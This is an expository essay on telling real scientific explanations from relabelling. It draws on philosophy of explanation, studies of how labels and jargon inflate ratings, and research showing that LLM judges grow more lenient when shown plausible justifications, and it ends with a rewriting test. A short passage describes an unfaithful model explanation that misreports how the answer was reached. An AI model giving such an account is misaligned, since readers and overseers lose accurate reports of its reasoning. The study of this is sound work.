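# Detecting AI-generated scientific explanations that name a phenomenon without explaining it

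## What separates an explanation from a name

A scientific explanation gives a reason why something happens, and people now often ask AI systems for one. A large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage, can produce a fluent paragraph in response to almost any why-question, but some of these paragraphs only give the phenomenon a new name. For example, if a user asks why iron rusts faster near the sea, a model may output that coastal environments are highly corrosive to iron, which restates the fact in more technical words. Philosophers and scientists complained about such answers long before computers existed, and their standard example comes from the theatre.

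Molière's 1673 play *The Imaginary Invalid* includes a mock examination for a medical degree. A doctor asks the candidate why opium makes people sleep. The candidate replies that opium has a dormitive virtue, a sleep-inducing power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The chorus of doctors declares him worthy to join them. When another doctor asks why rhubarb and senna purge the bile, he says they have a purgative power. The candidate is the hypochondriac of the play's title, as the philosopher Elanor Taylor notes in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, though later retellings usually give his line about opium to a doctor.

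Somebody who already knows that opium causes sleep cannot learn from the candidate's answer how large a dose it takes, whether boiling would ruin it, which other substances would work, or what might keep a patient awake despite it. Taylor compares this answer with an explanation from the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick: opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble peptides the body makes and so bind to the opiate receptors in the brain. From her explanation, one can predict that opium without its alkaloids should not cause sleep. A drug that occupies the receptors without activating them should stop opium from working, and a synthetic molecule of the right shape should have the same effect as opium.

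The nominal fallacy is the mistake of taking a name for an explanation. For example, people often say that a bird that has never seen a nest builds one by instinct. Here "instinct" means only that the bird builds without having learned to, which is the fact that needed explaining. Joseph Glanvill, whom Taylor quotes, complained in 1665 that explaining fire's burning by its heat was "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke observed that explaining digestion by a digestive faculty amounts to saying that something able to digest does the digesting. Nicolas Malebranche noticed how easy the method was, since a philosopher could credit fire with a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying, hardening and softening things.

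Taylor describes a dilemma for anyone who defends the candidate by saying that the virtue is a real thing in the opium, distinct from the sleep it causes. The answer is circular if the virtue is just the pattern of people falling asleep, and mysterious if it is something more, because nobody has said what.

### What the main accounts require

Carl Hempel's work set the terms for most later debate about explanation. His *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* treats an explanation as an argument whose premises describe particular circumstances and general laws, and whose conclusion describes the phenomenon. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the deduction must require at least one of the laws. For the explanation to be true, the premises must also be true.

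Hempel's example comes from John Dewey, who was washing glasses in hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, stopped, and then shrank back inside. The hot glass had warmed the cool air trapped beneath it, and the air expanded and pushed out the soap film. The air then contracted as it cooled with the glass. Without the gas laws to connect them, the warming of the air and the growth of the bubbles would be a mere sequence of events. Someone who knew the laws and the circumstances should have expected the bubbles, and Hempel held that this is how the explanation gives understanding.

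Hempel also considered an argument that contains no law: the bubbles expanded and then receded, therefore they expanded. The argument is valid but explains nothing, because its conclusion only repeats part of its premise. The candidate's answer has the same defect, but an extra phrase makes it harder to see. If "has a dormitive virtue" means "reliably brings sleep", the argument is: opium has a dormitive virtue; whatever has a dormitive virtue reliably brings sleep; so opium reliably brings sleep. The second premise looks like a law but is a definition. Substituting that definition into the first premise turns it into the conclusion.

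Whether a statement explains something or only names it depends largely on what one wants explained. Taylor points out that philosophers object less to the sentence "Laura fell asleep because she ingested opium, which has a dormitive virtue". Here the regularity that opium puts people to sleep can serve as the law. It helps explain why Laura fell asleep, but it cannot explain why opium has this effect.

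Philosophers of biology often expect an explanation to describe a mechanism instead of a law. On the mechanistic accounts described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), explaining an outcome means showing how organised parts interact to produce it. To explain how a nerve cell fires, a biologist cites the cell membrane, the channels in it, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. Molière's candidate, who says opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", identifies no parts and describes no steps between swallowing the opium and falling asleep.

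Requiring a mechanism is too strict a test for empty answers. A randomised trial can show that a drug brings recovery while its mechanism stays unknown, and "the drug did it" still supports a firm prediction about the next patient. Mechanists also disagree about how much detail is enough. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse gave a role to the opening and closing of membrane channels but left out the molecular machinery that moves them. Carl Craver calls it a "mechanism sketch" for that reason, while his critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. An answer can also list parts and still be empty. A paragraph about "complex interactions among neural circuits, hormones and environmental cues" names many parts, but no reader could infer from it what would happen if one of them were missing.

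James Woodward's account copes better with both kinds of case. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argued that an explanation has to answer what-if questions, that is, questions about how the phenomenon would differ if some condition changed. He worked through the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The textbook method cuts the wire into short pieces and treats each as a point charge dq, which contributes

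dE = (1/4πε₀)(dq/s²)

to the field at a distance s, where ε₀ is a physical constant. Adding up the pieces gives a field at right angles to the wire, of strength

E = λ/(2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit length and r the perpendicular distance from the wire.

This derivation would satisfy Hempel, but Woodward was interested in what else one can do with it. It shows that doubling the charge on the wire doubles the field, and that doubling the distance from the wire halves it. The same method of adding up pieces gives the field for a wire bent into a circle or wound into a coil, or for a charged sphere. The derivation also shows which factors make no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron and who built it.

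The changes in question have to be interventions, meaning deliberate changes to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. (Woodward also counts a natural process as an intervention if it acts in the same isolated way.) Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not bring on a storm, so a falling barometer can predict a storm without explaining it. Similarly, birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. This example is a problem for Hempel's account because a true generalisation covers it.

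Applying Woodward's test to the dormitive virtue means asking what would happen if opium had half as much of it. People would presumably sleep less, but only because that is what having less of the virtue means. No experimenter can change the virtue first and then observe the effect on sleep, because the sleep is the only sign that the virtue has changed.

Woodward held that the ability to answer a range of what-if questions is both necessary and sufficient for explanation. On his view, an explanation therefore need not include laws of nature. This suits biology and economics, where few generalisations hold strictly enough to count as laws.

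### Explanatory depth

An explanation can answer few what-if questions or many. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, accordingly replaced the old division between laws and accidents with a threshold and, above it, a continuum. Their example of something barely over the threshold is a formula for the height Y of a particular plant,

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where X₁ is the water it gets, X₂ the fertiliser, and U stands for unknown sources of error. Nobody would call this a law of nature. If it correctly gives the change in height that would follow from a change in water or fertiliser, it explains, but only in a shallow way. It will fail if someone pours the whole season's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of the physiology of growth should hold in many conditions where the formula breaks down, and it would explain more deeply.

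Comparing Galileo's law of free fall with Newton's laws shows how an explanation can gain depth. Galileo's law, h = 4.9t², relates the height of a drop in metres to the time it takes in seconds. It still holds for a drop from a different window, but it fails on Mars and for heights that are large compared with the earth's radius. Newton's laws cover those cases because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables, while Galileo's law leaves them implicit. Hitchcock and Woodward think that making explicit something the outcome depends on is perhaps the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another.

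Hitchcock and Woodward rate a generalisation on this scale by how well it holds when the system under study changes, not by how many other systems it fits. The candidate's formula fits opium, rhubarb, senna and fire equally well, but it can't be used to answer a what-if question about any of them.

Hitchcock and Woodward also construct a deliberately bad law by taking Galileo's equation and adding to the height a product of terms, (h − h₀)(h − h₁) … (h − hₙ), which equals zero whenever h is one of the chosen heights h₀ to hₙ. The altered equation gives the right time of fall at exactly those heights and the wrong time in between. They are inclined to say that it does not explain at all, and they compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. To rule out such cases, they require a generalisation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. When judging a language model's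 explanation, a handful of correct what-if answers is therefore weak evidence if those cases could have appeared in the model's training text, and untried cases close to the original are a better test.

A deeper explanation is not always more accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward allow that a rough formula fitted to data may be more accurate than a deeper theory within the formula's narrow range, and they suggest that this often happens in biology and the social sciences. Comparing explanations on familiar cases can therefore favour the shallower one.

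### Vitalism and the mysterious answer

In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky puts a similar demand in terms of belief, arguing that an explanation worth having changes what a person expects to see. His main example is vitalism, the doctrine that a special force, the *élan vital*, accounts for the difference between living and non-living matter. A vitalist would say that a hand moves when its owner wants it to because of élan vital. The answer feels like knowledge, Yudkowsky writes, but someone who has it still cannot predict whether the moving hand will give off heat or absorb it.

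An explanation with content makes some outcomes of an experiment more likely and others less. If there are four possible outcomes and an explanation fits them all equally well, each still has a probability of one in four, the same as if we knew nothing. Yudkowsky calls such an explanation a disguised hypothesis of maximum entropy, which means that probability is spread as evenly as possible across the outcomes.

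He lists four signs of a mysterious answer:

- It stops curiosity and does nothing to control anticipation.
- It has no moving parts, only a blank substance or force.
- The people who offer it take pride in how far the phenomenon lies beyond ordinary science.
- The phenomenon is as mysterious afterwards as it was before.

Of these signs, the most important for AI-written text is whether the explanation changes what a reader expects to observe. Pride in ignorance fits Lord Kelvin, whom Yudkowsky quotes as calling the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond" the scientific inquiry of his day, but a language model can write an equally empty paragraph without it. Lingering mystery is also a poor guide, because a technical term often makes a puzzle feel settled. The absence of moving parts is more helpful but has exceptions. Newton offered no mechanism for gravity, yet one can still use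 his law to calculate how long a stone takes to fall on Mars.

Vitalism is an awkward example. Yudkowsky mentions that Friedrich Wöhler dealt the theory a major blow when he synthesised urea, a component of urine, by ordinary chemistry. A reader objected in the comments that an observation could hardly damage a theory compatible with all of them, and a reply conceded "a fair point". Another reader argued that if vitalism ruled out synthesising urea, it was a perfectly good explanation that was false. That seems right about the claim that only living things can make the body's compounds. It does not rescue the bare reply "élan vital" to a question about why hands move, because that reply rules nothing out.

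Opinions also differ over phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning bodies gave off. Yudkowsky calls it a fake explanation, but Hempel allowed that the discarded theory had explained some aspects of combustion. Hempel's view fits the early theory better, because that version made a testable prediction. If burning releases a substance, what remains should weigh less, so metals that gain weight when they burn are evidence against the theory. Some defenders then proposed that phlogiston might have negative weight, which meant giving up the prediction. A false explanation repaired in this way can stop explaining anything.

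### Names that carry content

Names can still be useful. If a doctor attributes a sore throat to streptococcus, the patient can expect penicillin to help and the rest of the household to be at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates Hempel's treatment of statistical laws with John Jones, a patient with this infection who recovers after taking penicillin. The high recovery rate among people with the infection who take the drug explains his recovery, and without the diagnosis nobody could connect him to that rate. Stuart Glennan, a mechanist, calls the model of disease with one cause and one effect the sketchiest of mechanism sketches, but it still supports predictions. A doctor who calls the same sore throat "pharyngitis" has done little more than restate the symptom, because the word means "inflamed throat."

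In a similar example from chemistry, a white powder fizzes in vinegar. If the explanation is that the powder is a carbonate, we can predict that it will also fizz in other acids and that the gas will turn limewater cloudy, because chemists know a great deal about how substances with that composition behave. Calling the powder "effervescent" only lets us predict that it will fizz, since the word classifies substances by that behaviour.

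The same term can explain a phenomenon or only name it, depending on the question. If an engineer asks why a particular axle broke, the answer "metal fatigue" rules out a single overload and gives her reason to check the record of repeated stresses and inspect other axles with the same history. A student who asks why metals break under repeated stresses when they could easily withstand the same stress once learns nothing from that answer, because "metal fatigue" is the name for what he is asking about.

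The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce partly defended the "dormitive virtue" answer. In a passage reproduced in *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009), he agreed that the candidate had not given an explanation but found "good sound doctrine" in his answer, namely that something in the opium must account for the facts. Peirce had come to respect this move while studying mathematics, where he found that almost every really helpful step involves turning a description into a noun, as when "puts people to sleep" becomes "has a sleep-inducing power". *Extension, intension and dormitive virtue* (Legg, 1999) presents this kind of abstraction as a crucial and largely unnoticed step in much working inference. The noun lets one ask where the power is, how much of it there is, and whether alcohol will extract it.

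In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis tests whether such an answer has any content by checking whether it rules out some story about the causes. He imagines opium merchants who know that their product is inert and secretly give a real sedative to customers whenever they take it. The dormitive virtue answer rules out this story because it locates the cause in the opium's own properties. It also counts against the more ordinary explanation that patients fall asleep because they expect to. If the power is in the opium, then opium hidden in a patient's food should put the patient to sleep, and a convincing imitation should not.

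So the answer does give a little information to someone who knows only that people who take opium tend to fall asleep, namely that the opium causes the sleep. The examining doctor in the play already assumes this when he asks why opium brings sleep.

A further defence comes from metaphysics. Taylor describes philosophers who take the basic properties of matter to be powers and use them to explain the regularities in nature. Alexander Bird, for example, explains why there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium by uranium's disposition to chain-react and explode before it reaches that size. Taylor proposes that an explanation must report something the phenomenon depends on, and that the context determines which kind of dependence is wanted. The candidate's answer might therefore be acceptable in a metaphysics seminar but not in a clinic, where people want to know what they could change. Tests of predictive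 content apply the clinic's standard and do not settle the metaphysical dispute.

### A working definition

Relabelling, then, is giving a phenomenon a new name, or restating it, in a way that supports no prediction the plain description did not already support. Predictive content is whatever follows from an explanation about cases other than the one it was written to explain. In symbols, let D be the plain description together with the set-up of some other case, X the explanation, and O a possible outcome of that other case. X is a relabelling if

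P(O | D, X) = P(O | D)

for every such case and outcome. In words, adding the explanation never changes the probability that a well-informed person would give to anything.

Before applying this test, the tester has to fix both the description and how much the well-informed person knows. As the axle and opium examples show, a description that includes too much can make a good explanation look empty, and one that includes too little can make an empty explanation look good. The person's knowledge matters because someone who has never heard of carbonates learns nothing from the word "carbonate". Content, like depth, comes in degrees, so it also helps to ask how much the probabilities change and over how many cases.

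The definition does not depend on a text's length or accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an entry in a bird guide may be entirely accurate and still explain nothing about how the species develops or behaves. A text can also pass the test without explaining anything, as the barometer example shows. The definition identifies one fault, emptiness, which is easy to confuse with two others.

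Rusting iron can serve as an example for all three. "Nails rust faster by the sea because coastal environments are highly corrosive to iron" is empty, because a reader can't use it to predict what would happen to an inland nail sprayed with salt water.

"Nails rust faster by the sea because sea air contains more oxygen" is false, but it can be tested. It implies that an inland nail sprayed with salt water should rust no faster than one sprayed with fresh water, and a simple experiment shows that the salt-sprayed nail rusts faster.

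An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it misreports how the model reached its answer. Suppose a user asks about the nails and adds that a neighbour blames the salt. The model's output correctly gives salt as the cause and presents this as the result of weighing salt against humidity and temperature. If the same model's output gives humidity as the cause whenever the user leaves out the neighbour's remark, then the remark produced the original answer and the account of weighing is false. Experiments on nails can't reveal this, because the claim about salt is true and informative, so someone has to change the prompt and compare the answers.

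## Why readers and AI judges miss empty explanations

The easiest way to check an explanation is to read it and ask whether it seems to explain anything, but relabelling often passes this check. The sentence about coastal environments being corrosive to iron is true, fluent and on topic, so a reader who looks only for errors will find none. Psychologists have tested how people rate explanations like this, and researchers have more recently tested AI models that grade other models' output.

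### Labels

Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested whether adding a name to an explanation raises people's ratings of it. Each of 160 adults in the United States read one story about a person behaving oddly. In one story, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should. Half the participants read an explanation that only described a tendency, such as Randy's tendency to imitate people and obey commands. The other half read the same kind of description after a made-up name for the tendency, such as "Depathapy". On a scale from 1 to 7, explanations with a name averaged 4.40, and those without one averaged 3.40. The name accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.073).

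A second experiment, with another 160 people, called Randy's problem a "condition" in both versions. The version with the name still scored higher, averaging 4.39 against 3.58 (η² = 0.047). In a third experiment, participants also read that the condition caused the behaviour, and the gap shrank to 4.08 against 3.74. Giffin and colleagues conclude that a name leads people to infer a hidden cause. Lewis found the same small piece of information in the dormitive virtue, but here only an invented word supported the inference.

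In the first experiment, participants who saw the name also thought it more likely that somebody else with the same problem would act as Randy did (5.31 against 4.29). So a reader may feel that a label supports new predictions when a well-informed person would see that it doesn't.

In *Explaining without Information*, Hemmatian and Sloman found that people judged an explanation more comprehensive and more natural if its label was in common use, even when the label merely named the thing to be explained. In two of their four experiments, most participants could not report that how common the label was had influenced them.

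*What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman, 2020) extended the work to medical diagnoses in four experiments with 1,054 participants. In one scenario, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one replies, "Because he has perreptophobia." Some participants read that mental health experts accept this name, and others read that the two colleagues had coined it. Everyone read that nobody knows anything else about perreptophobia. People still thought the reply answered the question better when experts used the name (p < 0.001). They preferred explanations with a widely used name even when the text said that a disorder's symptoms occurred together by accident. Wide use of the name also made people more inclined to believe that the symptoms shared a cause, which the text had ruled out.

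Mental health professionals generally gave uninformative labels low ratings but still preferred the ones in common use, though the evidence for this preference was weaker (p = 0.039). When the experimenters drew attention to the difference between the labels, the preference disappeared among professionals but not among laypeople. In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman found a similar effect among American partisans, who rated a circular explanation as more informative if some political community used its label.

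Language models learn their vocabulary from what people write, so when they relabel something, they usually use a term that experts use. These experiments suggest that readers will find it especially hard to notice that such labels explain nothing.

### Neuroscience and other jargon

In the best-known experiments on empty scientific explanations, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, while the bad one only repeated the finding, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans trace the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. According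 to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018), such additions were irrelevant mainly because they relabelled, in neuroscience terms, information already in the description.

The 2008 study tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings that novices and students gave bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

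Longer explanations also get higher ratings, so extra length might have produced the result. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that length and neuroscience each raised ratings independently. They also asked 255 people to choose between a good explanation and a bad one. People usually chose correctly, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. The evidence is weaker for the related claim that pictures of brains make an explanation more convincing, and Weisberg and colleagues list several studies that failed to replicate it.

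The effect of neuroscience text has held up. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople. In the paper's own preregistered online study of 430 participants, neuroscience again raised ratings, mostly among those with less expertise. Unlike the original study, this one did not find that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones.

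Their participants also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and ratings varied about as much between phenomena as between good and bad explanations. Even some experienced neuroscientists gave two or three points to an explanation that only repeated the result. Over fifteen years, Väth and colleagues also asked 887 biology and biochemistry students to each rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. These students rated the good explanation higher without neuroscience (0.83) than with it (0.28), and rated the bad one near zero either way. This pattern became clear only after about 400 ratings, so a handful of readers can't settle whether a text explains anything.

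Jargon from other sciences has a similar effect. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants. One question was why some sweets give off light when crushed. The circular answer was that crushing the sweets can result in visible light, and the jargon version also included the claim that "charged leptons collide". Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations from 2.81 to about 3.49, less than half of the way to the 4.40 that complete explanations scored without jargon. Adding it to complete explanations made no detectable difference.

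Cruz and Lombrozo think that people notice something is missing from a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar words supply it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so participants can't have been relying on the words' meanings. The effect shrank when participants first had to answer a follow-up question that only the complete explanation would have helped with. In another experiment, participants tried to explain the phenomenon themselves and then rated the original text again. Ratings of circular explanations with jargon fell by 0.42, while ratings of those without jargon rose slightly.

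### AI judges

Developers often use language models as judges when there is too much output for people to read. One might expect these judges to do better than a layperson, since they have no prestige to defer to and know far more technical vocabulary. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 14 models that take both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and said whether the answer was correct. The proposed answer was wrong for 96 of the 180 questions in the main set. The researchers kept the answer fixed and varied the text that came with it.

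Three kinds of text supported the answer: a plain justification, the reasoning another model had produced with the answer, and a deliberately persuasive argument. There were also two controls. One was a generic paragraph, the same for every question, which began "After carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors" and never mentioned anything in the image. The other was a donor explanation, taken from another case to test whether it matters that an explanation matches its case. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

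| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning produced with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic paragraph | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Donor explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A plain justification misled the judges as much as techniques such as flattery and threats. To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R the share of right answers rejected, then

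d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the judge separates right answers from wrong ones better, and a lower c means that it accepts more of everything. The supporting texts lowered c by about 0.4 and made no clear difference to d′. The judges had become more lenient.

The generic paragraph had a slight effect in the opposite direction, raising c by 0.08, so text that only has the form of an explanation did not persuade the judges. But this doesn't show that they would catch a relabelling. The generic paragraph was easy to spot, since human raters gave it 1.96 out of 5 for coherence, against about 4.5 for the supporting texts. A relabelling addresses the specific case and uses the right vocabulary, so it looks much more like the plain justifications. The judges also had to decide whether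 an answer was correct, and a relabelling can accompany a correct answer.

The donor explanations made judges reject more answers, both right and wrong, including over half of the right ones. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reward an answer that ignores changed data. Results varied widely between models. The eight open models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they saw a supporting text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more. The researchers ran every commercial model at its lowest reasoning setting, but when they asked judges to reason first, supporting texts still raised the ratings of wrong answers. Telling judges to be conservative improved their rejection of wrong answers by a quarter on average, but made one model slightly worse.

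Supporting arguments can affect people and models differently. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 common-sense questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote a rationale for and against each answer. The study collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from 17 models of how likely each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). A rationale for a wrong answer raised people's ratings by nearly half a point and models' by 0.8 to 1.0. A rationale for a correct answer also raised models' ratings, but it lowered people's by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people suspect it is less certain than they had thought.

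Rationales against an answer also swayed people, lowering their ratings of correct answers by more than a point. None of these rationales contained new evidence. The same model could write a persuasive case for either side, so a rationale's persuasiveness is weak evidence that its side is right. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

### Scientists' ratings and automated ones

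Judging a new scientific idea is harder than answering a common-sense question, which has an agreed answer. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from the background and central puzzle of the scientists' own recent papers. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. Three AI judges then rated hypotheses using the same instructions. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any dimension, so they accounted for at most about an eighth of the variation. The judges scored nearly every hypothesis somewhat above the middle of the scale.

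The researchers also tested whether automated methods could identify which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. All the existing methods, including measures of unusual wording and of distance in meaning, performed near chance. A small model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better, reaching 69% for novelty in biology.

These results do not mean that the scientists were right and the judges wrong, because scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and experts often disagree with each other. In a separate set of conference reviews, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. For each of 98 research proposals, *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) split the expert raters into two groups, and the groups' novelty ratings correlated at only 0.26. Adjusting for the small number of raters raises this to about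 0.42, so even a perfect judge could not match such ratings closely.

Even if AI reviewers agreed more closely with experts, they could still miss empty explanations. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) found that AI reviewers agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other, and warned that an AI reviewer could be more consistent than people and still rely on spurious cues. A model trained on scientists' ratings learns what scientists like, so if they like familiar labels, it may give higher ratings to explanations that use them.

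### Optimising text to convince

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give a general argument for distrusting convincing output from AI. Let T mean that a piece of work achieves what it claims to, and C that it looks convincing. By Bayes's theorem,

P(T | C) / P(¬T | C) = [P(T) / P(¬T)] × Λ, where Λ = P(C | T) / P(C | ¬T).

The ratio Λ measures how much a convincing appearance should change someone's belief that a piece of work is sound. It is the probability that sound work looks convincing divided by the probability that unsound work does. Sound work usually looks convincing, so the numerator is already close to 1 and Λ depends mostly on the denominator. Unsound work used to look convincing fairly rarely, because making something persuasive took skill and effort. Developers now train models to produce text that people find plausible, which raises the denominator. If the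 denominator rises to match the numerator, Λ equals 1 and a convincing appearance is no evidence that the work is sound.

Kamitani and Shirakawa add that polishing a text cannot add information about the world that was missing from the data behind it. An AI judge that sees only the text faces the same limit. This is a theorem, given their assumption that neither the polisher nor the judge has any other source of information about the matter. The limit applies to false explanations more than to empty ones. Nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether salt speeds up rusting, but a reader with ordinary background knowledge can work out whether the sentence supports any prediction. Readers who miss an empty explanation could therefore often have detected it.

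Much of the paper is argument. The authors reason from what developers optimise for when they claim that training increases how often unsound work looks convincing, and when they warn that publication could stop being evidence of which findings are true. In their example of reconstructing images from brain activity, they assume for illustration that 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, which gives Λ ≈ 1.06.

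The measurements come from other studies. In one, reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's abstracts for genuine ones. In another, image reconstructions scored about 75% on a test where chance is 50%. But that test used the same features the method had optimised, and the reconstructions scored near chance on an independent measure. Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that the second study is a preprint they co-authored.

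### How much a favourable reading is worth

The results from Cai and colleagues allow a rough estimate of Λ for AI judges. When answers came with a plain justification, the judges accepted 87.4% of right answers and 70.3% of wrong ones, so Λ is about 1.24. If an answer had an even chance of being right, acceptance should raise that chance to about 55%. A rejection is more informative and should lower an even chance to about 30%, because the judges rejected wrong answers 2.4 times as often as right ones. These figures are averages for questions about images, and they concern whether an answer is false. Nobody has published a comparable figure for detecting empty explanations.

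A reader's approval is weak evidence that an AI-written explanation is good, especially when the reader is a layperson or the explanation uses an established technical term. An expert's approval is somewhat stronger evidence, though experts also miss bad explanations. Complaints are worth following up, particularly if the reader can say what is missing.

The experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo also suggest that raters could easily improve their judgments by trying to answer a follow-up question, such as the one about the inland nail and the salt water, before giving a rating.

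## Rewriting the explanation without its key term

A tester can turn follow-up questions like the one about the inland nail into a short routine. The routine requires only the explanation, a plain description of the phenomenon and a reader who knows the basics of the subject.

1. Remove the term that seems to do the explaining, and say the same thing in other words.
2. Replace the term with an invented word, and see whether the reader can still make the same predictions.
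3. List the what-if questions that the text answers.
4. Write down one result that the text rules out.

Suppose a microbiologist adds an antibiotic to a flask of bacteria. Nearly all of them die but a few survive, and she asks a language model why. One possible answer is "They show persistence", which is the usual name for this kind of survival. Another is "A few of the cells have stopped growing, and the drug kills only growing cells."

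### Removing the term

The physicist Richard Feynman described the rewriting test to American science teachers in a 1966 lecture, printed as *What is Science?* (1969). He had found a first-grade textbook with pictures of a wind-up toy dog, a real dog and a motorbike, each with the question of what makes it move. The answer in the teacher's edition was "energy makes it move". Feynman remarked that it would be just as good an answer to say that energy makes it stop. His test is to have pupils restate what they have just learned in their own language, without the new word. Without the word "energy", pupils have nothing to say about the toy dog unless they have learned how it works, for example by taking it apart and seeing that a spring unwinds and pushes the gears around.

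If we replace the key term in "They show persistence" with its meaning, we get "Some of them survive the drug", which the microbiologist already knew. When we replace "growing" in the same way, the other answer still explains why some cells survive: a few of them are no longer getting bigger or dividing, and the drug kills only cells that are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends a stricter version, named after the party game Taboo, in which players must convey a word without saying it or several related words. He also bans short synonyms and newly coined substitutes, and asks for a description of what one would observe or what is happening inside the thing.

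The ban on synonyms is important in microbiology. A writer who can't use "persistence" might write that the culture contains "a tolerant subpopulation", but that only restates the term. The consensus statement *Definitions and guidelines for research on antibiotic persistence* (Balaban, Helaine and colleagues, 2019) defines persister cells as a tolerant subpopulation and accepts "heterotolerance" as another name for persistence. "Dormant" is harder to judge. It adds information if it means that the cells do not grow and are less active, but not if it only means that they are in whatever state lets them survive.

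Rewriting can also reveal that a word has two meanings. Doctors call an infection persistent when the immune system fails to clear it, and Balaban and colleagues distinguish this from survival under an antibiotic. A paragraph could switch between the two meanings without any sentence being false, but the switch would be obvious once the writer had to spell out both.

Feynman gave no data on how well his test works. The nearest evidence comes from Cruz and Lombrozo, who found that people rated circular explanations with jargon lower after trying to explain the phenomenon themselves.

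### Using an invented word

Feynman retold the textbook story in *You Can't Base The Meaning Of A Science Lesson On A Word*, replacing "energy" with "Wakalixes". A child who hears that Wakalixes makes the toy go has learned just as much as one who hears that energy does.

For the bacteria, the new sentence might be "They show drellance." Someone who has never studied microbiology loses nothing, because "persistence" told him only that some of the bacteria survived. A microbiologist loses more, because from "persistence" she could predict that killing would be fast at first and then slow, that the survivors' descendants would be as susceptible as their ancestors, and that survival would depend only weakly on the dose. Balaban and colleagues list all three as features that distinguish persistence from resistance.

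The original sentence contained none of these predictions, though. It reminded her of things she already knew, and she worked out the predictions from those. An expert checking a model's output can easily credit it with reasoning she did herself, especially when she uses the term every day.

An informative word such as "carbonate" would fail the same substitution, so the tester should write out what the word supplied and identify what kind of knowledge it is. "Carbonate" supplies a chemical composition, whereas "persistence" supplies a list of things such cultures do, because Balaban and colleagues deliberately based their definition on observations and assumed no mechanism.

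The name explains even less when someone applies it to a single cell. *Seeing Bacterial Persistence Through Different Experimental Lenses* notes that researchers can identify a cell as a persister only after it has survived the drug and started growing again. "This cell survived because it was a persister" is therefore as circular as the dormitive virtue explanation. For a whole culture, the name at least rules out resistance, in which bacteria multiply despite the drug and pass this ability on.

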